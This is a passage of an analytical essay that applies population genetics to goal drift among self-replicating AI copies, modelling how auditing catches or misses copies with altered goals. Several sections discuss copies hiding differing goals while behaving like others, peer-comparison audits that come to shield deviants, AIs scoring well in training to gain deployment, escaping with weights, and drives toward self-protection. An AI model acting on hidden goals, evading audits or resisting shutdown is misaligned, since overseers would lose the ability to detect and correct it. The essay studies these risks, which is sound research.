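The formula assumes that populations are small enough for each change to finish spreading before the next begins. In very large populations, the two versions usually coexist, and John and Jain note that the share of copies with the worse version approaches the error rate divided by the disadvantage, or a/|s|. If one copying in a million turns a preference for spheres into a preference for cubes, and preferring cubes reduces replication by one part in a thousand, about 0.1 per cent of copies will prefer cubes at any time.

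A population can also recover without reversing its original error. Ohta's main example was transfer RNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins. Parts of its chain pair up to form stems that hold it in shape. A change on one side of a stem weakens the pairing, but a matching change on the other side can restore it, so the molecule works again with both letters changed. *near neutrality & compensatory evolution* (2010), a set of reading notes on Ohta's later work, describes how she expected this to happen in bursts, with slightly harmful changes spreading while the population is small and compensating ones following.

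This kind of recovery could make matters worse when the original change was to an AI's goals. Suppose that cubes take over despite being slightly harder to stack. A later change to the stacking routine could remove that difficulty, so that the copies replicate as well as the original sphere-builders did. They would still want cubes, but selection would no longer favour a return to spheres. A reversal might even become harmful if the new routine handled spheres badly. An observer could not tell from the recovery in replication whether the population had returned to its original goal.

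Recovery by either route can be slow. If reverse errors occur once in a million copyings and S is 10, a repair to any given damaged detail spreads through the population about once every 100,000 generations. A small population that grew to that size would need about 69,000 generations to repair half of its accumulated damage. Simons, Turchin and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *The deleterious mutation load is insensitive to recent population history* that recent human population growth has had too little time to reduce the burden of slightly harmful variants that had already reached fixation. Müller, Kaj and Mugal (2022) calculate in *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* that a population returns to balance more slowly after growing than after shrinking. A large AI population could therefore still carry many of the errors it acquired when it was small.

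### Muller's ratchet

The two-state formula treats each detail separately, as if copies could freely exchange good and bad details. In organisms that recombine, an undamaged gene can be moved from a damaged background to a better one. But a copy made from one parent inherits all of that parent's details. If a copy has an excellent mining routine and a slightly harmful preference for cubes, its descendants normally inherit both.

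The result is Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Suppose that each copying introduces an average of U harmful errors, each of which reduces replication by |s|, and that nothing reverses them. In a very large population, the number of harmful errors per copy settles into a Poisson distribution with a mean of U/|s|. If U is 0.1 and |s| is 0.01, the average copy has ten harmful errors. Only a fraction e^(−10) has none, or about 45 copies in a million. The ratchet then works as follows:

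1. The 45 undamaged copies replicate about 10 per cent faster than average, but about one in ten of their offspring acquires a harmful error. On average, the group neither grows nor shrinks.
2. Its actual size fluctuates by chance. Eventually there comes a generation in which no undamaged copy leaves an undamaged descendant.
3. Nothing can rebuild the lost group, since errors never reverse and two damaged copies can't combine their good parts. Copies with one harmful error are now the best in the population.
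4. The whole distribution moves up by one error. The new best group settles at about the same small size as the old one, and chance can eliminate it in the same way.

The speed of the ratchet depends on the size of the best group, n0 = N × e^(−U/|s|). John and Jain explain that the ratchet turns quickly when n0 × |s| is far below 1 and slowly when it is far above 1. When it is slow, the average wait for the next loss grows roughly exponentially with this product. For the population of a million, the product is 0.45, so the ratchet turns fairly quickly. For a billion copies, it is about 450, and the ratchet has practically stopped. More accurate copying would also slow the ratchet. If U fell from 0.1 to 0.01, a population of a million would have about 368,000 undamaged copies and a product of nearly 3,700.

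The ratchet can accumulate errors that are far too harmful to spread on their own. In the population of a million, a 1 per cent disadvantage gives an S of 20,000, so the chance of a takeover under the fixation formula is effectively zero. But when nearly every copy already carries several harmful errors, a copy with one more can still be among the best available.

Occasional reverse errors eventually stop the decline, because as damage accumulates, fewer details remain to be broken and more can be repaired. John and Jain simulated copies with 100 details, a 1 per cent cost for each harmful error, a U of 0.1, and reverse errors a hundredth as likely as harmful ones at each detail. Their results imply that a population of a thousand without recombination settles with about 78 per cent of its details in the worse state. With free recombination, the share would be about 10 per cent. Without recombination,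 each tenfold increase in population size lowered the share by only about 20 percentage points.

An AI population might avoid the ratchet more easily than bacteria can. If copies can compare details and take undamaged ones from each other, they are recombining. If they can restore details from a stored original, they can rebuild the best group after losing it. Both remedies depend on recognising which version of a detail is undamaged.

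Copying everything together also lets harmful changes spread alongside helpful ones. A much better mining routine might first appear in a copy that prefers cubes, and the preference for cubes would then spread with the routine. Good and Desai show that this can reverse the usual effect of population size. Large populations find more improvements, and when several improvements compete at once, these populations can accumulate more harmful changes even as they become better adapted. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* describes simulations by Gillespie in which adaptation could also make harmful changes accumulate faster in larger populations. The threshold of 1/(2Ne) is therefore most reliable when helpful changes are rare.

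### The drift barrier

Drift also limits how far selection can improve a trait. As a trait gets better, the remaining improvements usually become smaller. Once their advantage falls well below 1/(2Ne), they are barely more likely to spread than neutral variants, while slightly harmful errors continue to make the trait worse. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

Suppose that copies waste 1 per cent of their replication capacity and that each improvement halves the remaining waste. The first improvement gives an advantage of 0.5 per cent, the next 0.25 per cent, and so on. With an Ne of 1,000, the threshold is 0.05 per cent, and the fifth improvement falls below it. With an Ne of a million, selection can favour 14 improvements before the gains become too small, and with a billion it can favour 24. The barrier is soft, so a real population would hover around these levels and not stop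 at an exact point. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* adds that if errors are biased in one direction, the most common form of a trait need not be the best one.

The barrier applies to improvement that happens because some copies replicate more than others. An AI that deliberately tested new designs and installed the better ones could make improvements far too small for selection to favour, provided its tests could detect them.

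When copying accuracy improves through selection, drift limits how far it can improve, a limit called the drift barrier. In a population without recombination, a copy that halves its rate of harmful errors, U, gains a long-run advantage of about U/2, because its descendants carry less damage. When U falls below 1/Ne, this advantage falls below 1/(2Ne) and is too small for selection to overcome drift. With an Ne of a million, selection would therefore stop improving accuracy at roughly one harmful error per million copyings. Selection reduces neutral errors only when the same safeguards also prevent harmful ones, because avoiding neutral errors gives a copy no advantage.

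## Which changes in goals selection and policing would miss

A change in an AI's goals can waste time or resources, or lead auditors to remove its carriers, and both reduce replication. Let c be the share of replication lost to waste. Let p be the extra chance per generation that auditors catch and remove a copy because it carries the change. A fraction (1 − c)(1 − p) of normal replication is left, so when both numbers are small, the selection coefficient is

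s = −(c + p).

If building cubes reduces replication by 1 per cent and auditors remove an extra 2 per cent of cube-builders each generation, the selection coefficient s is about −3 per cent.

The chance p has to be the extra chance that auditors remove a cube-builder rather than a sphere-builder, because they also remove loyal copies by mistake. If they removed 5 per cent of each kind every generation, p would be zero. So p depends on how well auditors tell the two kinds apart as well as how many copies they inspect. If they inspect one copy in a thousand and recognise one in a thousand of the cube-builders they inspect, p is one in a million.

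The cost c can also be negative. Suppose dropping a rule about sharing fuel raises a variant's replication by two parts in a million. If auditors catch one carrier in a million per generation, s is still positive, and the variant spreads faster than a neutral one.

In the earlier example of auditors who catch one cube-builder in a million, c is zero and p is one in a million. The boundary between drift and selection, 1/(2Ne), equals p when Ne is 500,000. When Ne is below about 50,000, this policing has almost no effect, because cube-building takes over at 95 per cent or more of the rate it would without policing. When Ne is 5 million, it takes over at less than a two-thousandth of that rate.

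Very weak audits can therefore be enough in a large population. To make takeovers a hundred times rarer, auditors would have to catch about one cube-builder in 300 per generation if Ne were 1,000, but only about one in 300 million if Ne were a billion. Audits that never detect the change don't make takeovers rarer, however large the population is.

### Auditing by comparison with other copies

The calculation assumes that auditors judge every copy by a fixed standard, such as a written description of the original goal. They could instead compare copies with each other, which requires no record of the original. This works against any rare deviation that the auditors can see, including kinds nobody anticipated, but it stops working once a deviation becomes common.

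Suppose that auditors occasionally compare a copy with two others chosen at random, and remove it if both differ from it. Let a be the chance per generation that a given copy undergoes this check, and x the share of cube-builders. Auditors remove a cube-builder with probability a(1 − x)² and a sphere-builder with probability ax². The difference between these gives cubes a selection coefficient of

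s = −a(1 − 2x).

A lone cube-builder faces almost the full disadvantage, a. The disadvantage is zero when half the copies build cubes. Above half, the checks remove sphere-builders more often than cube-builders, so the policing protects cube-builders.

The table gives the rate at which cubes take over, relative to the rate without audits. Under both systems, a rare cube-builder has a one-in-a-million chance of being removed each generation.

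| Ne | Fixed standard | Comparison with two peers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 500,000 | 58% | 84% |
| 5 million | 0.045% | 15% |
| 10 million | 0.000004% | 1.7% |

Comparison with peers is weaker than comparison with a fixed standard because it works against cubes only until they make up half the population, and then works in their favour. It also doesn't favour the original goal, so if errors turn spheres into cubes as often as the reverse, the population will spend half its time on each in the long run. Under a fixed standard with an Ne of 5 million, it would spend less than 0.01 per cent of its time on cubes.

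Peer comparison can fail sooner in a population that splits into groups. If a single cube-builder founds a distant settlement and the auditors there compare only local copies, cube-builders are the majority there from the start. Comparing whole copies would also fail in a very large population where each copy differs from the original in its own small ways, because no two copies would match. Auditors would have to compare copies one detail at a time.

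### Why final goals might be almost free

If auditors watch only behaviour, neither kind of audit will catch a copy with different goals, such as the cube-builder, while it acts like the other copies. There is a general argument that it would act like them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The robot can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to protect itself. More computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would also try to become more efficient, store its data redundantly and spread copies of itself across different places, so that no single accident could destroy them all. None of these reasons depends on chess, so a robot devoted to checkers would have the same reasons to behave this way.

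Spheres and cubes also require matter and energy, and a copy that stopped to build either one early would fall behind copies that kept expanding. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post about which values would spread through space, uses the term "convergent preemptive colonization argument" for the idea that agents with different values may all colonise first and pursue those values later. The post cites Carl Shulman, who argued that a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people would expand nearly as fast as one that wants only to spread.

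Having a final goal could be only a tiny disadvantage. A self-replicating spacecraft would carry engines, fuel, factories and vast technical knowledge, and instructions for the distant future would add little to the load. If they slowed the spacecraft by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. If replication slowed in the same proportion, the selective disadvantage c would be one in a trillion, and drift would outweigh it in any population with an Ne below 500 billion. The difference between two final goals could be even smaller, since instructions for cubes need be no longer than instructions for spheres.

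Selection would still favour patience, because copies that spend their resources early leave fewer descendants. But a patient cube-builder and a patient sphere-builder would do equally well. Christiano suggested, and Tomasik disputed, that owners of capital could keep a constant share of influence. To do so, they too would have to avoid spending their capital too soon.

A copy with no final goal might replicate slightly better than a copy with one. A copy that lost its instructions about solids, for example, would save the space they take up. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) lists a related exception to the rule that AIs protect their goals: a system might delete parts of its goals if they take up a lot of storage and it expects never to use them. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely, but in a large enough population, selection could favour the deletion without any copy choosing it.

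Training already raises a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces rewarded behaviour. An AI that wants reward will try to score well, but so may an AI that wants paperclips in the far future, so that it is deployed and gains the power to make them. Many other long-term goals would give an AI the same reason to score well, so training does little to favour one over another.

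The post also gives a reason such goals may not be perfectly neutral. An AI with a long-term goal might try to escape with its weights, or mistake a test for a real opportunity to seize power. Either could get it retrained or withdrawn, whereas an AI that cared only about staying in use would have less reason to take the risk.

### Where values affect replication

Shared drives would lead agents with different goals to seek many of the same things, but not necessarily equally hard. A copy that wants as many solids as possible has a reason to settle every star it can reach, while one that wants a single perfect sphere could stop after the first star. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gives the example of agents that dislike causing "space pollution". They would probably expand less, or less efficiently, than agents that value spreading for its own sake.

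Goals also affect how much risk a copy will take. Suppose a bet triples a copy's resources half the time and destroys it otherwise. A copy that wants the highest expected number of solids would accept, while a copy that wants to be sure of building at least a few would refuse. Over ten bets, a gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, but its expected resources grow to about 58 times what it started with. If thousands of gamblers bet independently, they will probably outgrow the cautious copies as a group. If one event decides each bet for all of them, they will probably all be destroyed. In either case, a difference in attitude to risk is unlikely to be neutral.

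Differences between final goals could also disrupt cooperation. Omohundro expects copies to keep protecting themselves even when many others exist, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A cube-builder that knew the others wanted spheres would have a stronger reason to distrust them, since they would eventually use any fuel it gave them to make spheres. It might hoard fuel and lose the benefits of trade, or try to recruit other cube-builders and attract attention.

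This weakens the argument from foresight. Copies that plan far enough ahead to postpone building can also foresee that they will disagree when building starts. The cube-builder's goal stays neutral only if the cube-builder doesn't know that its goal differs, or judges that it would lose more than it gained by acting on the difference early.

Competition would make every such cost more important. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Robin Hanson expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger than among people today. He reasons that owners could make new minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it. He sees no reason for the minds' values to drift at a very different natural rate from ours.

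Suppose that a copy earns 100 units per generation, needs 99 to keep running and spends the last one on replication. A habit that wastes a tenth of a unit uses 0.1 per cent of the copy's income but 10 per cent of its replication budget, so c is 10 per cent. If upkeep took 50 units, leaving 50 for replication, the same habit would make c 0.2 per cent.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that selection will shape what AIs want. He expects AIs to differ from each other, later AIs to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds to spread faster than others, and he says these three conditions are enough for natural selection. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must merely avoid getting caught. The second has every option the first has and a few more, so it will usually do better. Hendrycks also argues that an AI obsessed with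 paperclips would do badly among rivals without "such senseless obsessions".

The example about the law is persuasive for rules that limit what a copy may do now. The paperclip example is weaker, because an AI could put off making paperclips until the competition was over and compete as hard as the rest. Its obsession would be a disadvantage only if it affected the AI's behaviour before then.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Hendrycks's case is purely verbal and calls for a formal model like those used in evolutionary biology. To account for neutral goals, such a model would have to include the size of each goal's effect on fitness. The three conditions show that some traits will spread faster than others, but not that every difference in goals has an effect on fitness greater than 1/(2Ne).

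In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could meet the three minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfish AIs would necessarily result. People have bred many dogs to be gentle by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This meets all three conditions, yet it favours obedience over selfishness because the breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AIs in much the same way. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous. Even then, they think superintelligent AIs would probably direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind competition.

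Deliberate selection of this kind is policing, and the breeder's choices enter the formula through p. It can leave more room for drift than blind selection does. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin, who wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. If an AI population's auditors controlled all replication, any detail they had no way to detect would be neutral, even if it would have been selected against in the wild.

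According to Hendrycks, selection would be weak only if adaptation were slow, there were few different agents, and there were little competition. Near-identical copies that share their resources and follow a common plan might meet all three conditions, but a population scattered across competing settlements probably would not.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on how the goal changes. A change only in what to build at the very end could be nearly neutral, but a change in timing, ambition or constraints is much less likely to be.

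| Change in the goal | Effect before building begins | Likely effect on s |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes instead of spheres | None, if the copy behaves like the others | Close to zero |
| Build one solid instead of as many as possible | Less reason to expand | Clearly negative |
| Start building a little earlier | Fewer resources for replication | Negative |
| Ignore a rule against taking others' fuel | More options, but a risk of getting caught | Positive or negative, depending on audits |
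| Cubes, with distrust of sphere-builders | Less cooperation | Negative while cubes are rare |

Even the first row holds only up to a certain population size. With an Ne of a trillion, selection could act on a difference of half a part in a trillion. Any slight side effect of wanting cubes, such as a planning routine that runs a fraction slower, might then keep copies that want cubes from taking over.

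### When the environment changes

A change can be neutral in one environment and matter a great deal in another. In 1980, the geneticists Daniel Dykhuizen and Daniel Hartl ran competitions between bacteria that differed only in which natural version of an enzyme they had. With normal metabolism intact, the versions did about equally well. When the experimenters disabled an alternative pathway for processing the same food, some versions did measurably worse than others. The alternative pathway had hidden the difference between them. Kimura called this latent potential for selection in neutral variants the Dykhuizen–Hartl effect.

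Kimura later made this effect part of a proposal about how major new groups of organisms arise. Herrick (2023), in *Kimura's Theory of Non-Adaptive Radiation and Peto's Paradox*, describes its four stages:

1. A population escapes from an existing selective constraint.
2. Neutral variants multiply, and drift carries some of them to fixation.
3. In a new environment, some of the accumulated variants turn out to be useful.
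4. Competition between groups and individuals then produces extensive adaptation.

The proposal was partly a reply to critics who thought that truly neutral changes could not be very important in biology. It remains speculative. Herrick supports it with evidence that mammal groups with more varied chromosomes tend to contain more species. This correlation fits the proposal but doesn't show that the variants were neutral when they spread.

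The third stage could happen quickly in a large AI population. In the earlier example of a trillion copies after a million generations, about 0.1 per cent, or a billion copies, have an altered version of any particular detail. Suppose one such alteration is a preference for cubes, and the copies now have to stockpile finished solids in limited space. Cubes stack without gaps, while equal spheres can fill at most about 74 per cent of the space. If this gives cube-builders a 1 per cent advantage in replication, they will grow from 0.1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 700 generations. The lineage of a single new cube-builder with the same advantage would usually die out by chance, but a billion cube-builders are too many to be lost that way.

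Better auditing would also count as a change of environment. If auditors who had watched only behaviour acquire a tool that reads stored goals, the chance of detection, p, might jump from zero to one half. If they use a fixed standard and cube-builders are still rare, they can remove them within a few dozen generations. If cube-builders have already taken over, the whole population would fail the same standard. Auditors who instead compared copies with each other would then remove any remaining sphere-builders.

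The hidden differences appear at the end of the plan, in what the copies build. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly argues that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. If copies stop replicating when they start building, the difference between spheres and cubes would appear only after selection could no longer act on it.

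### Whether a neutral detail can matter morally

A detail's effect on replication does not indicate how much it matters morally. If people care about part of a goal but neither selection nor auditors affect it, that part could drift in no consistent direction, as the real value of beliefs did in Eicher's uncorrelated runs.

How much this would matter depends on whether value is fragile. Yudkowsky has argued that losing a single component of human values could ruin the future. A civilisation that kept our other values but lost our dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also argues that a near-ideal future is fragile, and discusses the possibility that value is a product of several factors. If ten factors each reach 80 per cent of their best level, multiplying them gives about 11 per cent of the best possible value, while averaging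 them gives 80 per cent.

The difference is even greater for drift. In the population of a trillion, each copy has errors in about a thousand of its million details. If the value of what a copy builds is the share of details that are still correct, 99.9 per cent of the original value remains. If each wrong detail instead multiplies the value by 0.99, the same errors leave only about 0.004 per cent.

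Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series as MacAskill's, replies that a narrow target need not be hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Similarly few possible genomes produce wings, but natural selection produced them more than once. People in the future might similarly aim at a very good outcome.

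This reply is less reassuring about neutral details. Engineers discarded designs that didn't fly, and selection removed animals whose wings worked badly, but no such process corrects a detail of a goal that affects neither replication nor auditing. The copies would have to care about the original goal and check for departures from it, and a copy whose goal has already changed may no longer want to change it back.

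If the AI was misaligned from the start, fragility instead implies that random changes are very unlikely to make its goal a good one. People who see no value in a universe full of spheres also lose nothing when cubes replace them. But some neutral details could still make a bad outcome much worse. Suppose that two programs can control a factory equally well, but one suffers while it runs. If both use the same energy and pass the same audits, chance alone would decide which one the copies run on billions of worlds.

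## The effective population size of AI copies

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the effective population size, Ne, equals the number of copies. This is true if the population stays the same size and every copy has the same chance of being a source for the next generation. Real populations rarely meet either condition, and their Ne is often far below the number of individuals. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) cites an estimate of around 10,000 for the Ne of humans, although there are about eight billion of us. The paper also gives formulas for the Ne of customs and skills that people learn from each other. These formulas don't depend on genes, so they carry over fairly easily to AI copies.

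### Unequal copying

In a population of constant size N, each copy makes one successor on average, but some make more than others. If σ² is the variance in the number of successors, then

Ne = (N − 1)/σ²,

or about N/σ² in a large population. When chance picks the sources evenly, σ² is almost exactly 1 and Ne equals N. Suppose instead that a million out of a billion copies make a thousand successors each and the rest make none. The variance is 999, so Ne is only about a million. Two new copies chosen at random then have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a source, the same as in an ordinary population of a million.

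*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives an example in which ten parents have 75 offspring in total. If half the parents have ten offspring each and half have five, Ne is 10.1. If three parents have 25 each, it is 3.1. If one has 50 and another has 25, it is 1.8.

In nature, the number of surviving offspring can vary enormously between parents. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, describes marine animals that produce many drifting larvae, nearly all of which die. A few lucky families supply most of the next generation, and Ne can be between a hundredth and a millionth of the head count. An AI population that spread through space might be similar if most of its probes failed and each survivor filled a star system with its descendants.

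Copies could also have more equal numbers of successors than chance would produce. If every copy made exactly one successor, σ² would be zero and Ne would be infinite, so no variant would spread or disappear by chance. But each lineage would still gain copying errors at the usual rate, so the copies' goals would slowly diverge.

### Changing numbers

If the size of a population changes, its Ne over a period is the harmonic mean of its sizes, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N over those generations. For nine generations at a billion copies and one at ten, this is

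10 / (9/1,000,000,000 + 1/10) ≈ 100.

The ordinary average is about 900 million. The harmonic mean is the right average to use because drift removes a fraction 1/N of the variety in a population of N copies each generation. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains that the small generations therefore account for most of the loss. Here drift removes 10 per cent of the variety in the one small generation and about one part in 100 million over the nine large ones combined.

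Deffner and colleagues compare a steady population of 500 with a population of 1,000 that fell to ten members ten generations ago and then recovered. The larger population has an Ne of about 92. If one act of learning in ten produces something new, they expect the larger population to have 41 versions of a custom and the smaller one to have 223.

A single crash matters less over a longer period. If a population of a billion spends one generation in a million at ten copies, its Ne is about 10 million. But settling space could cause a crash at every move. Suppose each new settlement starts with ten copies, which double in number every generation until there are a billion. Each move removes about a fifth of the variety in the founders' home population, so about half is gone after three or four moves. If each settlement starts with a single copy, the first move removes all the variety.

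Different settlements would lose different variants, so the population as a whole could stay varied. Charlesworth (2009) notes that limited migration between groups greatly raises the Ne of the whole population, while frequent extinction of local groups lowers it.

### Three ways to make a trillion copies

Whoever runs an AI population can decide which copies act as sources. This choice can matter far more than the number of copies.

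Under peer copying, any copy can be the source of another. If all copies are equally likely to be the source, a trillion copies have an Ne of a trillion, and selection can act on differences of about half a part in a trillion. Ne also depends on who is in contact with whom. Deffner and colleagues simulated networks of a thousand learners. When every pair had the same chance of being connected, Ne equalled the head count. It was much lower when a few hubs had most of the connections, and higher than the head count when learners copied mainly from close neighbours, because this evened out the learners' influence.

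Under rotating masters, managers pick a few of the current copies in each generation and make all the new copies from them. The other copies leave no descendants. Deffner and colleagues show that Ne then equals the number of masters. With a hundred masters, Ne is 100 and the threshold, 1/(2Ne), is 0.5 per cent, even with a trillion copies running. A variant that reduces replication by 0.1 per cent would take over at about 90 per cent of the neutral rate, whereas under peer copying it would almost never take over. A neutral variant that spreads to every copy would do so in about 200 generations instead of two trillion.

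Having few masters makes very weak audits useless but thorough audits easier. Auditors would have to catch a cube-building master about one time in 31 to make takeovers by cube-builders a hundred times rarer. That would be hard to do for a trillion copies, but perhaps not for a hundred.

Under a fixed master, every copy comes directly from one stored original that never changes. If one copying in a thousand introduces an error, about one copy in a thousand has an error, however long the copying continues, because each error disappears with its copy. Companies that run many instances of a language model from the same stored weights use roughly this arrangement.

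The formula for Ne is misleading for a fixed master, which never changes and so has no new errors to pass on. Because each generation has a single source, the formula gives an Ne of 1, which suggests extremely rapid drift. Drift would be that rapid if each generation's only master were a copy of the previous one, because any error in it would immediately reach every copy.

The important difference is copying depth, the number of copying steps between the original and a copy. The table compares a trillion copies after a million generations, with one neutral error per thousand copying steps.

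| Arrangement | Ne | Copying depth | Errors in the average copy | Differences between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer copying | 1 trillion | 1 million | About 1,000 | Almost every error is in only some of the copies |
| A hundred rotating masters | 100 | 1 million | About 1,000 | Almost every error is in all of the copies |
| Fixed master | Not meaningful | 1 | 0.001 | Almost all copies match the original |

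For neutral details, depth determines how far the average copy is from the original, and Ne determines whether the copies have moved away from it together.

A large population can be only a few copying steps from the original. If every copy makes one more copy in each round, a single original can become a trillion in 40 rounds. The furthest copies are then 40 steps from the original and, at one error per thousand steps, have 0.04 errors on average. If each copy instead made only one successor, the trillionth would be nearly a trillion steps away. Replacing a worn-out master with a fresh copy once every thousand generations would add about a thousand steps in a million generations, or one error on average.

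### When improvements carry other details with them

Selection on one trait can lower Ne for all the traits that copies inherit with it. Biologists call the spread of a helpful change to the whole population a selective sweep. Other details can spread with the change, as the preference for cubes did with the better mining routine. This is called genetic hitchhiking, and John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described it in 1974. According to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, a sweep may reduce variety in only a small part of the genome if organisms mix their DNA, but in bacteria it can eliminate variety across entire chromosomes. AI copies that inherit everything from one parent would be like the bacteria, so a sweep could eliminate variety across all their inherited traits.

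In *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, Neher (2013) estimates that a sweep takes about ln(N × s)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. Among a trillion copies, a mining routine with a 1 per cent advantage would take over in about 2,300 generations.

Suppose this happens to the trillion peers after a million generations. Before the sweep, almost every copy still has the original version of any given detail, so a vote on each detail would recover the original goal. After the sweep, every copy has the thousand or so errors of the copy in which the routine first appeared, so a vote would reproduce those errors.

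Messer and Petrov (2012) point out in *The McDonald-Kreitman Test and its Extensions under Frequent Adaptation* that selection on linked traits can't change the rate of neutral substitution. Sweeps only make the substitutions arrive in bursts, so the average copy is no further from the original than it would be without them.

If sweeps keep happening, a neutral detail's fate depends on whether it happens to be in a copy that acquires an improvement. Gillespie called this effect genetic draft and showed in *The neutral theory in an infinite population* (2000) that it persists even when the population is infinite. In an online exchange with the philosopher Robert Skipper, published in *Molecular Evolution Activities* (2004), Gillespie added that drift can still overwhelm draft in small populations.

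Draft also changes the threshold for harmful variants. Good and Desai show that sweeps can make one line the ancestor of the whole population sooner than the roughly 2N generations that drift needs. With occasional sweeps, this takes only about as long as the wait for the next one, which is

1 / (2N × Ub × sb)

generations, where Ub is the rate of helpful changes per copying and sb is their advantage. Suppose that one copying in a billion produces a 1 per cent improvement. In a population of a million, a sweep then begins about every 50,000 generations. Variants that reduce replication by much less than two parts in 100,000 accumulate almost as if they were neutral. That threshold is 40 times higher than the head count alone would suggest, and doubling the population would double it again.

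In much larger populations, several improvements spread at once and compete with each other. The relevant time is then roughly ln(sb/Ub)/sb, or 1,600 generations in this example, and hardly depends on the number of copies, so the threshold would be around 0.06 per cent even for a trillion copies. This assumes that improvements never run out. Once the copies had perfected their technology, the sweeps would stop and the threshold would eventually fall.

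Neher warns against describing the effect of draft as a smaller Ne, because the population would not behave like a small neutral one. Messer and Petrov tested this by simulating a chromosome in a population of 10,000. They found no single Ne that predicted how often harmful mutations of four different sizes spread in any of their scenarios. In one run, the best estimate was about 8,500 for one size of mutation and 5,500 for another. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.05 per cent, that gap changes the predicted chance of fixation about 400-fold.

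Harmful errors can lower Ne without any sweeps, an effect called background selection. In the Muller's ratchet example, only about 45 copies in a million had no harmful errors. If the ratchet has practically stopped, as it has in a population of a billion, all copies in the long run descend from this undamaged group, so a neutral variant that arises in a damaged copy will almost certainly disappear. A billion copies therefore have an Ne of only about 45,000 for neutral details.

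Ne can be a smaller fraction of N in larger populations. *Power-law scaling of the effective population size in a branching particle system* (2024) shows that, in a model of moderate selection, Ne can grow as a power of N, with an exponent that depends on the strength of selection. If the exponent were one half, a trillion copies would drift like a population of a million.

### Lewontin's paradox

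The neutral theory predicts that a species' genetic variety will be proportional to its population size. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out how badly this prediction fails, and the mismatch became known as Lewontin's paradox. Vince Buffalo compared 172 kinds of animal, estimating the population size of each from its body size and geographical range. The estimates varied over 12 orders of magnitude, but genetic variety varied over only three.

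Sweeps and background selection both remove variety, but they probably don't explain the whole pattern. Buffalo calculated how much they would remove, using estimates from a fruit fly on which selection has strong effects, and found that it was far too little. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity*, found clear signs of one or both processes in 178 primate species. Variety was on average 40 per cent lower in the parts of the genome where DNA mixes least than in those where it mixes most, and the difference tended to be greater in species with a larger Ne. Other explanations that Galtier lists include repeated population crashes and lower mutation rates in species with a larger Ne.

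Biologists can't reliably predict Ne from head counts in animals, and the same is probably true for AI copies. But if a log recorded which copy made which, researchers could trace any two copies back to their common ancestor and calculate Ne directly.

### Upgrades as bottlenecks

An upgrade can have the same effect as a sweep, but in a single step. If engineers develop a new version from one copy and replace the whole population with its descendants, the population passes through a bottleneck of one. If this happens every 10,000 generations, Ne is about 10,000, whether a billion or a trillion copies are running.

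Upgrades can also spread variants that selection would otherwise keep rare. In an earlier example, building cubes reduced replication by one part in a thousand, but new errors kept about 0.1 per cent of copies preferring cubes. In a population of a trillion, that preference would practically never take over by drift. But if engineers base an upgrade on a randomly chosen copy, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it prefers cubes and that all copies end up building them. With one upgrade every 10,000 generations, cubes would take over after about 10 million generations on average.

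The engineers could avoid the bottleneck by adding the new routine to each existing copy without changing anything else. This would be easy if the routine were a separate program, but it might be impossible if the improvement came from further training, which could alter the network weights that encode the goal.

### Difficulties in applying Ne to AI

The formulas assume that each generation replaces the last all at once, but some AI copies could run for a million years while others copied themselves every hour. Charlesworth notes that Ne is much lower than the head count in populations with members of many ages, and that it often describes drift correctly only after enough time has passed. A population that had been through few rounds of copying might never reach that point.

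In a growing population, Ne also depends on which aspect of drift it is meant to measure. Suppose one sphere-builder and one cube-builder produce a trillion copies between them, with each copy's parent chosen at random. Two of the new copies have an even chance of sharing a parent, which corresponds to an Ne of 2. But the proportions of sphere-builders and cube-builders stay extremely close to half, as they would in a population of a trillion. Deffner and colleagues recommend the measure based on shared parents for studying how alike the members of a population become, and the measure based on proportions for studying changes in how common a variant is.

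Deffner and colleagues find that traits that spread in different ways each have their own Ne, so a single AI could have several. For example, a copy might get its network weights from one of a hundred masters and its stored instructions from any of a trillion peers. A slightly harmful goal could then take over if it were in the weights, but not if it were in the instructions.

Perhaps the greatest difference from biology is that designers can choose which copies to keep. Suppose they test a million copies and build the next generation from the ten with the best scores. If the scores are pure noise, Ne is about 10. If the scores partly reflect inherited skill, descendants of past winners tend to win again and Ne is even lower. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models selection on a noisy trait and likewise predicts an Ne far below the actual population size.

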